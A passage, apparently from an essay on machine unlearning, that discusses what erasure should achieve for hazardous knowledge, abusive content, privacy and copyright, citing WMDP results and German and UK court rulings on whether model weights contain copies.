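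O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, but not to precise knowledge, such as how to alter a virus. Rathi and Radford's results support the claim about knowledge. Their models trained with token filtering knew very little medicine, yet learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

For hazardous knowledge, then, the sensible goal is to remove the model's ability to recognize the right answer while keeping its ability to recognize the topic. A model that can tell which of four laboratory methods works is useful to someone who already has a list of candidates. On WMDP, a developer would want the edited model to score like a reference model but still identify the questions as being about dangerous biology.

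Abusive material is harder to divide this way, because detecting it well can take detailed knowledge of slurs, coded phrases or what abuse looks like in a picture. One solution is for a company to erase the concept from its image generator and screen for it with a separate classifier on its own servers, so the generator doesn't need to recognize it. But if the company publishes the generator's weights, anyone who runs them can leave out the classifier, and the erasure alone has to stop the generator from producing the concept.

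Privacy is the strongest reason to remove recognition of the answer. If a model can no longer generate the name of a person's illness but correctly answers yes when asked whether it is epilepsy, it still discloses the diagnosis. The facts that best survive unlearning with WHP tend to be well connected, so facts about a much-discussed public figure may be harder to erase than facts about a private person with the same legal right to erasure.

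Copyright is different, because one bit of information about a song is worth almost nothing. The legal dispute is about whether a model's weights contain a copy, and courts have disagreed. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case over song lyrics brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters in Germany. The court held that the models had memorized the lyrics and that this counted as copying. The same month, in Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store Getty's pictures.

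The Munich court ruled the same way in July 2026, when GEMA won against the music generator Suno over six songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court reasoned that a model copies a song if someone can get the original back out of the model. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also keeps only an approximation of the original. Suno has to pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026). All three rulings come from courts of first instance, so the losing side can appeal.

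Under the Munich court's reasoning, it matters whether the model can reproduce the work. A model that can pick the real chorus from four candidates has shown at most two bits of information about it, far less than a copy would contain. A court would find it harder to decide whether a model like Hu and colleagues' contains a copy, because that model needed further training before it could again continue passages from a Harry Potter novel. A developer facing a copyright claim learns more from trying to make the model reproduce the work, before and after brief retraining on other text, than from asking it recognition questions.
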